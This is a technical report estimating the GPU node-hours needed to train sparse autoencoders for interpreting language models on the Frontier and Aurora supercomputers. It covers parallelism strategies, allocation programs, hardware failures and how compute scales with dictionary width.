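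At peak speed, emulating FP32 with three BF16 passes would be about 3.2 times as fast as native FP32 on Aurora's GPU, but only 1.3 times as fast on Frontier's MI250X (derived). So Frontier's strong FP32 hardware is useful to a team that insists on 32-bit multiplication. I see little reason to use it for a whole run, given how well BF16 has worked.

### What the 64-bit hardware contributes

Neither the six matrix products nor the optimizer needs FP64. According to AMD's *The EPYC CPU and INSTINCT MI250X GPUs in Frontier* (2023), each MI250X compute unit can do 256 matrix operations per clock cycle in FP64, 256 in FP32 or 1,024 in BF16. Autoencoder training uses BF16 and leaves the FP64 mode idle. Aurora does FP64 arithmetic in its vector units, which are also idle for most of a dense step while the matrix units work.

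The MI250X's 64-bit circuits can process two FP32 numbers at once, which AMD calls packed FP32, and this doubles the vector speed in that format. The optimizer does FP32 vector arithmetic and could use this feature, but it would run no faster because memory bandwidth limits it. It performs only about a dozen operations on each weight and moves 28 bytes to do so, or about 0.4 FLOP per byte. The MI250X's vector units need about 15 FLOP per byte to reach their ordinary FP32 peak (both ratios are derived).

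The memory bandwidth is more useful, because sparse autoencoder training needs a lot of it, as physical simulations do. *rl-triton* (2026) gives up to 3.35 terabytes per second for the 80-gigabyte H100, about the same as the MI250X's 3.2. But the MI250X has only 39% of the H100's BF16 speed, so it has about 2.5 times as much bandwidth per unit of BF16 arithmetic (derived). A sparse step with a small batch would therefore reach a higher share of peak BF16 speed on Frontier than on H100s, though it wouldn't necessarily finish sooner.

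### Splitting the dictionary or copying it

A team that wants to use several GPUs for one autoencoder can split the dictionary among them or give each GPU a full copy.

If the GPUs split the dictionary, each one processes the whole batch with its own latents, and the GPUs sum their partial reconstructions. Each GPU can then update its own weights with no further communication except small exchanges for shared offsets. The main traffic is one reconstruction per token, or B × d numbers.

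With full copies, each GPU processes its own share of the batch. Its gradient covers every weight in the autoencoder but reflects only that share, so the GPUs have to combine all 2 × d × M gradient numbers before updating. The ratio of the two amounts is

copying ÷ splitting = 2dM ÷ Bd = 2M ÷ B.

With 131,072 latents and a batch of 4,096, copying the dictionary creates 64 times as much traffic as splitting it (derived). Lieberum and colleagues report minimal communication when they split the dictionary and high overhead when they copied it.

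If two Frontier nodes train this autoencoder at a width of 3,584 and 30% utilization, the arithmetic takes 25 milliseconds per step. The nodes exchange 32-bit numbers. If each node holds a full copy of the autoencoder, it has to send 3.8 gigabytes per step, which takes 38 milliseconds at the network's peak speed. If the nodes split the dictionary instead, each sends 59 megabytes, which takes 0.6 milliseconds. These times and data volumes are derived.

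Giving each GPU a full copy of the weights also lowers the arithmetic intensity, because each one moves all the weights for only a fraction of the tokens. With a batch of 4,096 tokens spread over eight GPUs, each handles 512, and the intensity of a dense step falls to about 80 (derived), below the balance of both machines. Dividing the optimizer's work among the GPUs can recover some of the lost intensity, as *AERIS* (2025) describes for the training of the weather model that ran on Aurora.

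Unlike JumpReLU, TopK also requires an exchange of candidate scores, but the extra traffic should be modest. With 128 active latents, two candidates exchanged for every latent kept, and 6 bytes per candidate, the exchange adds about 1.5 kilobytes per token. The reconstruction takes about 25 kilobytes per token in BF16 at a width of 12,288 (both figures derived).

OpenAI's 512-way split would take 64 Frontier nodes. At 30% utilization, the encoder's matrix multiplication for 131,072 tokens would take about 1.8 seconds, and summing the reconstructions across nodes in BF16 would take about 64 milliseconds at peak network speed (both derived, for a width of 12,288). Both times grow in proportion to the batch, so a larger batch doesn't change their ratio, but it spreads fixed overhead, such as the optimizer step and the delay in starting each exchange, over more tokens. *Comparative Study of Large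 Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) also recommends large batches on Frontier because its network is slow relative to those of machines built for AI.

Many autoencoders don't need to be split. One with 131,072 latents and a width of 3,584 needs 15 gigabytes for its FP32 weights, gradients and optimizer statistics (derived), and each of a Frontier node's eight GPUs has 64 gigabytes. A team building a suite like Gemma Scope could train a separate autoencoder on each GPU and avoid this traffic for most of the suite.

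### Why methods for deep networks don't carry over

Large language models usually need other ways of sharing the work. One is pipeline parallelism, in which each group of GPUs holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and batches move from one group to the next. AERIS divided its 40-billion-parameter model into 20 stages. An autoencoder has two layers, so it could have at most two stages.

Another method, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), spreads the weights of each layer over all the GPUs. Just before a layer runs, every GPU collects the weights it is missing, ideally while it is still computing the previous layer. An autoencoder has only two layers, each with half the network's weights, so there is little earlier computation to overlap with the transfer. For OpenAI's largest autoencoder, one layer would take up about 412 gigabytes in BF16 at a width of 12,288 (derived), far too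 much for one GPU to hold.

Gao and colleagues call both methods inapplicable for this reason. They could still overlap computation with transfers from the host (the central processor and its memory) and with some of the encoder's gradient exchange, but the improvement was small. CLT-Forge describes FSDP as suboptimal for cross-layer transcoders and reports that splitting the dictionary across GPUs was faster and used far less memory per GPU than copying it to each one.

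### Waiting for the host

Training a narrow dictionary can be limited by data transfer rather than arithmetic. The host takes the same time to send each batch to the GPUs whatever the number of latents, but a smaller dictionary needs less arithmetic, so below some width the GPUs finish a step before the next batch arrives. Splitting the dictionary across GPUs makes this worse, because every GPU then needs the whole batch.

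Lieberum and colleagues had this problem on TPUs. For their 16,384-latent autoencoders, they copied the autoencoder across chips as much as possible, so that each chip received only part of the batch. For all the wider ones, they split the dictionary across chips as much as possible. They advise dividing the batch only enough to make the transfer slightly faster than the training step.

Frontier has more spare bandwidth for sending activations to its GPUs. Smith and James give a host memory bandwidth of 200 gigabytes per second, so sending eight copies of a 59-megabyte batch takes at least 2.3 milliseconds, while a dense step with 16,384 latents takes about 6.3 milliseconds at 30% utilization (both derived). Ideal sparse kernels would cut the step to about 1.4 milliseconds (derived), and the GPUs would have to wait for data. A team could avoid this by sending each activation to only one GPU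 and copying it to the others over the links between GPUs.

### Do the sparse kernels run on AMD and Intel GPUs?

OpenAI wrote its sparse kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programs. Triton's compiler generates code for both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to *rl-triton*, so the kernels should run on Frontier with little or no rewriting. Intel maintains its own version of the compiler for its GPUs. But there seem to be no published tests of the kernels on Frontier's MI250X or Aurora's GPU, and settings that work well on Nvidia's chips may be slow on others. The MI250X, for example, runs threads in groups of 64, while Nvidia's GPUs use groups of 32.

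CLT-Forge has a more portable alternative, which builds the sparse decoder from a standard PyTorch operation that looks up rows of a table and adds them. PyTorch, the most common machine-learning framework, runs on both machines, and AERIS used it on Aurora and on LUMI's MI250X accelerators. This operation covers the decoder's forward pass, but a team would still need to check that the backward pass is fast.

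Kernels written in CUDA would be harder to move. Allen and colleagues describe Aurora's support for both CUDA and HIP, AMD's equivalent, as experimental. A team could begin with dense code, which needs only ordinary matrix multiplication.

### A realistic utilization range

No one has published utilization figures for autoencoders on Frontier or Aurora, so the best guide is the training of other large networks. *Democratizing AI* timed the training of language models with up to 640 billion parameters using AxoNN, a program that spreads training over many GPUs. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) tested models with up to a trillion parameters. AERIS reports results for both Aurora and LUMI.

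| Work | Machine | Nodes | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix product | Frontier | One GPU | 65% |
| AxoNN, 5 billion parameters | Frontier | 64 | 41% |
| AxoNN, 80 billion | Frontier | 1,024 | 36% |
| AxoNN, 320 billion | Frontier | 4,096 | 22% |
| 2023 study, 22 billion | Frontier | Not stated | 38% |
| 2023 study, 1 trillion | Frontier | Not stated | 32% |
| AERIS, 26 billion | LUMI | 1,008 | 35% |
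| AERIS, 1.3 billion | Aurora | 1,920 | 22% |
| AERIS, 40 billion | Aurora | 10,080 | 38% |

The Aurora percentages fit the measured node speed of 2,645 TFLOP/s, not the nominal peak. AERIS lists a nominal 458 TFLOP/s per GPU, but its percentages imply about 440 (derived), which matches the speed that ALCF measured.

The 65% of peak that Frontier reached on a single matrix product reflects the software as much as the chip, so it isn't a hard limit. The same test reached 90% on Nvidia's A100. Frontier's HPL-MxP run, which used carefully tuned code, achieved about 77% of peak over the whole benchmark. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which trained a language model on Frontier, reports 87% of the achievable speed on a single node after the team adjusted the model's width to suit the hardware. If "achievable" there means 125 TFLOP/s per GPU, that is 57% of the nominal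 peak (derived).

Untuned code can do much worse. *Democratizing AI* reports that one matrix product in its 320-billion-parameter model ran at 6% of peak, while the others reached 55%. The slow one used PyTorch's default arrangement of the two matrices in memory. The program now times three arrangements during the first batch and keeps the fastest. This made the slow product nearly eight times as fast and cut the model's total computing time per batch from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds. Autoencoder training also multiplies matrices in several arrangements, so a team on Frontier should run the same check before starting a long job.

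The 2023 study also measured an arithmetic intensity of over 180 FLOP per byte and concluded that memory wasn't the limit. The conclusion is right, but the margin is smaller than the study suggests, because it puts the machine's balance at about 1 FLOP per byte, while the nominal BF16 figure is 120.

Autoencoders have some advantages over these models. They need no pipeline, which AERIS lists as a source of lost time, and most need only one node or a few. DeepMind reached 50.8% utilization on TPUs, so high utilization is possible. But on Frontier, 50% would mean running the entire training step at more than three-quarters of the best speed measured for a single matrix product. For dense training on either machine, 20% to 40% is a reasonable range, and 30% is the middle estimate. The range equals about 310 to 610 TFLOP/s for a Frontier node and 530 to 1,060 for an Aurora node (derived).

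Sparse training should have lower utilization than dense training, because the optimizer, the TopK selection and the scattered memory access take time but add almost no FLOPs. Utilization of 10% to 30% seems plausible for large batches, counting only the encoder's forward product, but this is an untested guess. At 10%, a sparse run would still finish in half the time of a dense run at 30%, since it needs only a sixth of the arithmetic (derived).

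## How many node-hours would the published runs take?

Repeating Gemma Scope would take about 38,000 node-hours on Frontier, or roughly four hours of the whole machine. Even on pessimistic assumptions, each published run would use less than 1% of Frontier's node-hours in a year. The individual estimates are much less certain than this 1% limit, and the one for Claude 3 Sonnet could be off by a factor of nine in either direction.

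### From FLOP to node-hours

A run's node-hours equal its total FLOP divided by (node peak in FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600). A Frontier node has a BF16 peak of 1,532 TFLOP/s, so one node-hour is 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak and about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ at 30% utilization. The table applies the formula to Gemma Scope, using the lower of its two reported budgets, 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. The Aurora columns use the node speeds that ALCF measured. All the figures are derived.

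| Format and utilization | FLOP per Frontier node-hour | Gemma Scope on Frontier | FLOP per Aurora node-hour | Gemma Scope on Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 100% | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ | 11,000 | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6,600 |
| BF16, 30% | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 38,000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 22,000 |
| BF16, 10% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 114,000 | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 66,000 |
| FP32 matrix, 30% | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ | 152,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 226,000 |

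The table includes an FP32 row because DeepMind described its experiments as 32-bit. The multiplications probably ran in BF16, though, so the second row is the fairer comparison. A team that wanted extra precision on Aurora could use TF32, which would take about 44,000 node-hours at 30% utilization (derived).

Training Gemma Scope on all of Frontier for four hours would be impractical. The largest autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B alone needs about 440 node-hours, so it would have to run on about 110 nodes to finish in that time. Each training step would then last less than 4 milliseconds, not much longer than a node takes to send the batch to its GPUs. A more practical plan is to use 100 nodes for 16 days, with most autoencoders each training on a single node (all figures derived).

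### Every run in one table

The low, middle and high cases combine a range of FLOP totals with a range of utilization:

- Dense training runs at 40%, 30% and 20% of BF16 peak.
- Sparse training runs at 30%, 20% and 10%, counting only the encoder's forward product.
- Extraction from a Kimi-sized model runs at 30%, 11% and 5%. The last two are the estimates for Goodfire's run on different GPUs.

"Reported" means the developer published a compute total. "Rebuilt" means the total comes from a formula and mostly published inputs. "Assumed" means the total depends largely on guesses or design choices. All node-hours are derived and rounded to two significant figures.

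| Run | Basis | Frontier, low | Frontier, middle | Frontier, high | Aurora, low | Aurora, middle | Aurora, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Reported | 29,000 | 38,000 | 61,000 | 17,000 | 22,000 | 35,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Rebuilt | 91,000 | 210,000 | 450,000 | 53,000 | 120,000 | 260,000 |
| GPT-4 autoencoder, dense | Rebuilt | 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 17,000 | 35,000 | 69,000 |
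| GPT-4 autoencoder, sparse | Rebuilt | 6,600 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 3,800 | 8,700 | 23,000 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million latents | Assumed | 6,000 | 49,000 | 450,000 | 3,500 | 28,000 | 260,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, extraction only | Rebuilt | 120 | 320 | 700 | 67 | 180 | 400 |
| 61-layer study, dense | Assumed | 25,000 | 34,000 | 52,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

The middle case for Gemma Scope 2 is 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, halfway between 2 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it is about 8 × 10²² FLOP, the geometric mean of the lowest and highest estimates. I wouldn't put much weight on the Claude 3 Sonnet figure.

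The GPT-4 rows cover only the autoencoder. Running GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens would add roughly 10,000 to 28,000 Frontier node-hours at 30% utilization (derived), which could more than double the sparse total.

Aurora looks 1.7 times as fast per node throughout the table because the table assumes the same utilization on both machines. But the two machines ran at nearly the same speed per node on HPL-MxP, so a team would need to time its own code to know whether it would get that advantage.

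Goodfire's Kimi extraction took 60 node-hours on eight-GPU nodes. The table lists 320 node-hours for Frontier because a node with eight H100s has about five times the BF16 peak of a Frontier node (derived).

Studying one layer of the Kimi-sized model, with a million latents and 10 billion tokens, would take about 1,600 Frontier node-hours (derived, with extraction at 11% utilization).

### How much time the machines offer

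Without downtime, Frontier's 9,856 nodes would provide 86 million node-hours a year, and Aurora's 10,624 would provide 93 million (both derived). Using the older count of about 9,400 nodes would lower Frontier's total to 82 million.

Scientists get this time through three programs. At Argonne, 60% goes to INCITE, 30% to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) and 10% to discretionary projects (Martin, 2025, *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update*). The Department of Energy uses ALCC to support work related to its missions and to bring in new users.

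For July 2026 to June 2027, DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offers an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora through ALCC. The program gets between 10% and 30% of each machine's allocatable time. If 20 million node-hours is at most 30% of Frontier's allocatable time, Frontier has at least 67 million allocatable node-hours, or 77% of the total if every node ran all year (derived).

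Typical awards differ enormously between the programs:

- INCITE expects most awards for 2027 to fall between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per machine. For 2026, INCITE (2026) gave one nuclear physics team a million on Frontier and 1.2 million on Aurora.
- ALCC has capped requests at 2 million node-hours on either machine, according to DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*. In the 2025 round, 56 projects shared over 38 million node-hours, as insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) reports. That averages about 680,000 each across all the program's machines (derived).
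- Oak Ridge's discretionary awards are typically 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier. Argonne's have no set size and usually last three to six months, according to ALCF's *Director's Discretionary Allocation Program*.

The next table compares each run's middle case on Frontier with a discretionary award of 20,000 node-hours, an INCITE award of 500,000, and the 20 million offered through ALCC. All its figures are derived.

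| Run | Share of a discretionary award | Share of a small INCITE award | Share of ALCC's Frontier hours | Time on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 190% | 8% | 0.19% | 3.9 hours |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 1,060% | 42% | 1.1% | 21 hours |
| GPT-4 autoencoder, dense | 300% | 12% | 0.30% | 6.1 hours |
| GPT-4 autoencoder, sparse | 75% | 3% | 0.07% | 1.5 hours |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million latents | 240% | 10% | 0.24% | 5.0 hours |
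| Kimi K2 Thinking, extraction only | 1.6% | 0.06% | 0.002% | 2 minutes |
| 61-layer study, dense | 170% | 7% | 0.17% | 3.5 hours |

### Too big for one program, too small for another

Most of these runs need two or three times a typical discretionary award but are small by INCITE's standards. INCITE may consider a request too small if it is under 20% of the average award, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. That threshold is between 100,000 and 400,000 node-hours, depending on where the average falls in the expected range (derived). Of the runs in the table, only Gemma Scope 2 has a middle case above 100,000 node-hours.

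There are two exceptions, one for algorithm development that needs a large fraction of the machine for a short time and one for projects that need some other feature of the machines. The first might suit a team building sparse kernels for a very large dictionary. INCITE also accepts large collections of loosely connected runs, and a suite of autoencoders is one. It has given 200,000 node-hours on Frontier to a project on language models for public health, according to Crivelli Group's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program*, so it sometimes makes awards near the bottom of this range.

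ALCC seems the better fit for a project the size of Gemma Scope. It lists its awards as small to medium, accepts AI projects, and doesn't require the department's sponsorship. But it emphasizes the department's missions, so a team would have to argue that studying the internals of language models serves one of them. The team would also need working code when the award starts, because ALCC takes back a percentage of unused hours in November and March.

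Competition for node-hours is another obstacle. For 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and a smaller Argonne machine, and it supported 75 projects (OLCF, 2026). One of those projects, on foundation models for materials, received a million node-hours on Aurora.

Storage may be harder to justify than compute. INCITE asks for a specific justification from projects that need more than 1 petabyte of temporary space at once, and the 61-layer study needs 8.7 petabytes. The archive attached to Frontier wouldn't solve this, because OLCF limits each project to 200 terabytes there, and a single layer of the study takes 143 terabytes.

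### Which assumption matters most

The largest uncertainty in the node-hour estimate for a run on a closed model comes from unpublished details. If the model is open, the team knows the width and chooses the number of tokens, so the number format and the efficiency of the code matter most. The table lists derived factors for how much each assumption changes the node-hours when the others stay fixed.

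| Assumption | Range | Change in node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 to 100 billion | 12.5 times |
| Number format | BF16 or FP32 | 4 times on Frontier, 10 on Aurora |
| Kernels, GPT-4 autoencoder | Sparse at 20% or dense at 30% | 4 times |
| Activation width, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,096 to 12,288 | 3 times |
| Utilization, dense training | 40% to 20% | 2 times |

These factors multiply, so the high case for Claude 3 Sonnet is 75 times the low one. The number of training tokens, if Anthropic published it, would remove more of the uncertainty than any benchmark on Frontier could.

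The number format has a large effect, but the team chooses it, and BF16 has worked well. Utilization varies less but is harder to control, because it depends partly on how well the code is tuned. The 20% to 40% range assumes tuned code. One badly arranged matrix product in AxoNN ran at 6% of Frontier's peak, and at that rate all of Gemma Scope would take 190,000 node-hours (derived). I therefore think a team should run a timing test on one node before requesting any time. INCITE asks for such measurements, made with the code the team will use, and both centers give out discretionary time for collecting them.

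### Failed runs

Published totals generally cover the runs that produced the released autoencoders, and may leave out time lost to hardware failures. One test on Frontier had a high failure rate, but it was probably not typical of ordinary runs. In *Multi-stage Approach for Identifying Defective Hardware in Frontier*, Hagerty, Warner and Webb ran 50 one-hour jobs on 4,096 nodes each, and 17 failed. They had raised the voltage of the memory controllers and chosen a program that was unusually good at exposing faults. The jobs also ran between September 2022 and January 2023, when the machine was new.

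Later tests with a cosmology program give a better estimate of the failure rate. Two rounds totaling 148 jobs, each on 2,500 nodes, produced 35 failures. Since a job took 75 to 90 minutes, that is about one failure per 13,000 node-hours (derived, allowing for jobs that stopped early). At that rate, training Gemma Scope would involve about three failures. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents takes about 27 node-hours, so even a team that never saved its progress would usually lose less than that per failure (both derived).

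Splitting a dictionary across many nodes makes a run more vulnerable to hardware failures, because one failed node stops them all. With sparse kernels, OpenAI's 16-million-latent run would occupy 64 Frontier nodes for nearly ten days, and about one failure would be expected in that time. If the team saved its progress every two hours, the failure would waste about 64 node-hours on average, or 0.4% of the run (all derived). Saving also takes some time, but hardware failures still seem to add little to the total.

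Slow nodes may be a greater nuisance than broken ones, because in a job split across 64 nodes, the other 63 have to wait for the slowest. In six months of routine checks, Hagerty and colleagues recorded 2,796 failures in about 563,000 runs of a memory bandwidth test, but only 451 in 1.3 million runs of the other tests. They traced the memory bandwidth failures to a performance problem on a small group of nodes and suspected a software bug.

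### Sweeps, evaluation and labels

Hyperparameter sweeps, in which a team trains many small autoencoders to choose settings such as the learning rate, can use much more compute than failures. The rebuilt total for DeepMind's released autoencoders is 5% to 21% below its reported budget. If all of that gap is exploratory work, it equals 1,800 to 8,500 Frontier node-hours (derived). DeepMind had already trained many autoencoders by then, so a team new to both the method and the machine would probably need more.

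The runs used to fit OpenAI's scaling laws may have taken more compute than its final sparse autoencoder run. A hundred runs at the last labeled mark on OpenAI's compute axis would need about 19,000 Frontier node-hours at 20% utilization (derived), which is more than the middle estimate for the final run.

Evaluation would take far less compute than training. Suppose a team uses 10 million tokens to measure how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on an autoencoder's reconstructions. Testing 2,000 autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B would then take about 220 node-hours, or 0.6% of the node-hours for training (derived). Tests that train a separate classifier for each concept would take longer.

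Labeling the latents is the biggest omission I can find. A dictionary of a million latents is hard to use until someone knows what each one represents, and there are far too many for people to describe. The usual method is to show a language model passages that strongly activate a latent and have it write a short description.

Labeling a million latents would take about 220 Frontier node-hours (derived), assuming a model with 70 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens per latent at 30% utilization and writes 100 at 5%. These inputs are guesses. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about a ninth as many node-hours.

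| Dictionary | Latents to label | Labeling (node-hours) | Training, middle case (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, one sparsity setting each | 34 million | 7,600 | 38,000 for the full suite |
| Gemma Scope, all settings | 150 million | 33,000 | 38,000 |
| GPT-4 autoencoder, live latents | 15.6 million | 3,400 | 15,000 with sparse kernels |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, live latents | 11.7 million | 2,600 | 49,000 |
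| 61-layer study | 64 million | 14,000 | 34,000, with extraction |

All the figures in the table are derived except the count of latents being labeled in full. Labeling every latent in Gemma Scope would take nearly as many node-hours as training the suite. A team could avoid most of this by labeling latents only when someone looks at them. But checking the labels, by testing whether another model can use them to predict when a latent is active, could easily double the node-hours needed.

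Studying a reasoning model also takes node-hours to generate text. Generating 10 billion tokens with Llama 3 8B takes an estimated 370 Aurora node-hours. If generation time grows in proportion to active parameters, a Kimi-sized model would need about 1,500 node-hours for the same number of tokens (derived). The real figure would probably be higher, because such a large model has to run across several nodes.

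## How large a dictionary could an exascale machine train?

Using the whole machine for a year, Frontier could train a dictionary of about 3 billion latents for one layer of a model like GPT-4 (derived). This estimate assumes that a trend OpenAI measured on much smaller dictionaries continues. A dictionary of a trillion latents would take thousands of years and far more GPU memory than Frontier has.

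### How incomplete are the published dictionaries?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic considers its largest dictionary complete. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents. Templeton and colleagues thought they had quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains, even in the single layer they studied. They expected finding every feature in every layer to take much more compute than training the model did. Anthropic called this cost-prohibitive in its announcement.

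Templeton and colleagues looked for gaps by testing concepts that Sonnet could clearly recall. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested how a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary has a latent for it, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counting how often each name appears in text like the training data. A dictionary with N live latents had roughly an even chance of including a concept that appears once in N tokens. At that rate, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example,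 latents for large non-capital cities and for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

### Extrapolating from OpenAI's trend

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4 autoencoders of several widths to convergence and found that the number of tokens this took grew as the 0.65 power of the number of latents, M. The compute per token grows in proportion to M, so

compute to convergence ∝ M × M⁰·⁶⁵ = M¹·⁶⁵.

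A dictionary with a billion latents would be 60 times the size of OpenAI's largest. Training it would take 14 times as many tokens and 850 times as much compute (derived). The table starts from the middle estimate for OpenAI's run, which assumes sparse kernels, a width of 12,288 and 20% utilization. The memory column covers the weights, optimizer statistics and moving average at 32-bit precision. All the figures are derived except OpenAI's 40 billion tokens.

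| Latents | Tokens | Frontier node-hours | Time on all of Frontier | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 40 billion | 15,000 | 1.5 hours | 6.6 terabytes |
| 100 million | 130 billion | 280,000 | 29 hours | 39 terabytes |
| 1 billion | 570 billion | 13 million | 54 days | 0.39 petabytes |
| 10 billion | 2.5 trillion | 570 million | 6.6 years | 3.9 petabytes |
| 1 trillion | 51 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 13,000 years | 390 petabytes |

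At 30% utilization, training a dictionary with a billion latents would take 8.5 million node-hours, or a tenth of Frontier's annual capacity, and training one with a trillion would take Frontier about 8,700 years (both derived). The trillion-latent run would also need more than three times as much text as Gemma 3 27B was trained on.

The billion-latent run comes to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for pretraining GPT-4 (derived). Training dictionaries of that width on just two layers would take more compute than pretraining GPT-4, so Anthropic's remark about covering every layer looks right.

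The same formula gives the widest dictionary the machine could train in a given time. Both columns are derived, and the last uses a more pessimistic assumption, explained below.

| Time on Frontier | Node-hours | Latents, if tokens grow as M⁰·⁶⁵ | Latents, if tokens grow as M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary award | 20,000 | 20 million | 19 million |
| Small INCITE award | 500,000 | 140 million | 97 million |
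| Large INCITE award | 2 million | 330 million | 190 million |
| All of ALCC's yearly hours | 20 million | 1.3 billion | 610 million |
| The whole machine for a year | 86 million | 3.2 billion | 1.3 billion |

### Why the trend probably understates the compute

The extrapolation starts from a run that hadn't converged, so every figure for a converged dictionary should be higher by an unknown factor. The exponent is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues describe the individual fits for GPT-4 as noisy, because they tried only widely spaced learning rates and the number of tokens depends on the learning rate. Using the exponent for GPT-2 small, about 0.6, would lower the 850-fold increase to about 690-fold (derived).

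A more serious problem is that each latent learns from fewer and fewer examples if tokens grow more slowly than latents. Gao and colleagues write that the fitted trend "must break at some point". The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that a concept just common enough to get its own latent would appear about 2,400 times during OpenAI's run, 570 times in the billion-latent run and 51 times in the trillion-latent run (derived).

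Templeton and colleagues considered the case where an autoencoder must see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it. The number of training tokens then grows in proportion to the number of latents, and compute grows with the square of the number of latents. On that assumption, training a billion latents would take 53 million node-hours, or 62% of Frontier's annual capacity, and training a trillion would take Frontier about 600,000 years (both derived).

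### When memory runs out

Each latent has 24,576 weights at a width of 12,288. OpenAI's method stores 16 bytes per weight in total, or 0.39 megabytes per latent. Frontier's 5.0 petabytes of GPU memory could hold about 13 billion latents, and Aurora's 8.8 petabytes about 22 billion (all derived). The practical limits are lower because the latents' scores also need memory.

In a run of a year or less, compute time would limit the size of the dictionary before Frontier's memory did. A team could also fit more weights in memory by dropping the moving average and storing the optimizer statistics in a 16-bit format, which would halve the bytes per weight. Even then, a trillion latents would need about 200 petabytes (derived).

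A dictionary of a billion latents would need at least 768 Frontier nodes to hold its weights and optimizer data. Training would take nearly two years on 768 nodes and about 130 days on 4,000. At the failure rate estimated earlier, a node would fail about every three hours and stop the whole run (all derived). The team would have to save the 0.39 petabytes of weights and optimizer data often enough to limit the time lost to failures.

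### What would make wide dictionaries cheaper?

Sparse kernels cut compute by at most a factor of six at any width, so they don't change how fast it grows. The mixture-of-experts design that both OpenAI and Anthropic suggested could slow the growth. A small router would send each token to one of E groups of latents, and the encoder would score only that group. The encoder's arithmetic per token would then be

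2 × d × (E + M ÷ E),

where the first term is for the router and the second for the chosen group. With 64 groups, the arithmetic for a billion latents would fall 64-fold, to about 200,000 node-hours. The formula is at its lowest when E is the square root of M. With that many groups, compute to convergence would grow as only the 1.15 power of the number of latents (all derived).

Those savings are an upper limit, because the design leaves other parts of the job as large as before:

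- For a billion latents and batches of 131,072 tokens, the optimizer's updates would take at least 65,000 node-hours at Frontier's peak memory bandwidth (derived). Memory bandwidth would then limit the training of a very finely divided dictionary, unless the optimizer skipped latents that weren't used.
- The number of tokens doesn't fall. Running GPT-4 over 570 billion tokens would take roughly 140,000 to 400,000 node-hours, about as much as training the 64-group dictionary or more. For a model like Kimi K2 Thinking, extraction would take about 61,000 (both derived).
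- The machine still has to store all the weights, so the limit of about 13 billion latents stays where it was.

The design could also reduce the dictionary's quality. If a concept appears in tokens that the router sends to different groups, each group may learn its own copy, and the dictionary would hold fewer distinct concepts than its size suggests. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Templeton and colleagues tested the design.

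Templeton and colleagues also hoped to learn rare features from less data. One idea was to use gradients from the language model, which show how much each part of an activation affects the model's predictions.

A team with a narrower question could instead train its autoencoder on text about that subject. A chemical that appears once in a billion tokens of web text might appear once in 100,000 tokens of chemistry papers. If the frequency rule depends on the autoencoder's training text, a dictionary with 100,000 live latents would have an even chance of including that chemical. But Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rule depends on the autoencoder's training data or the language model's, because the two were so similar.

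### Do wider dictionaries work better?

Larger dictionaries do better on most measures, at least at the sizes OpenAI tested. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-2 small autoencoders of many widths for known concepts. They also switched off latents one at a time to see how many of the model's word predictions changed, on the theory that a meaningful latent should affect only a few. More latents generally improved both results. In wider dictionaries, simple word patterns also better predicted when a latent would be active.

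The gains in reconstruction shrink quickly, however. For GPT-4 autoencoders trained to convergence with k active latents per token, Gao and colleagues fitted

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The second term doesn't depend on M, so it sets a floor on the error that widening the dictionary can't lower. With 128 active latents, the predicted error is 0.231 for 16.8 million latents, 0.199 for a billion and 0.182 for a trillion, and the floor is 0.177 (all derived). Going from 16.8 million latents to a billion would therefore reduce the error by 14% while using 850 times the compute. These predictions are rough because OpenAI's plot of this fit covers dictionaries of around 10,000 to 100,000 latents.

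Reconstruction is also a poor measure of how useful a very wide dictionary is. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible activation, though researchers would learn nothing from such a dictionary.

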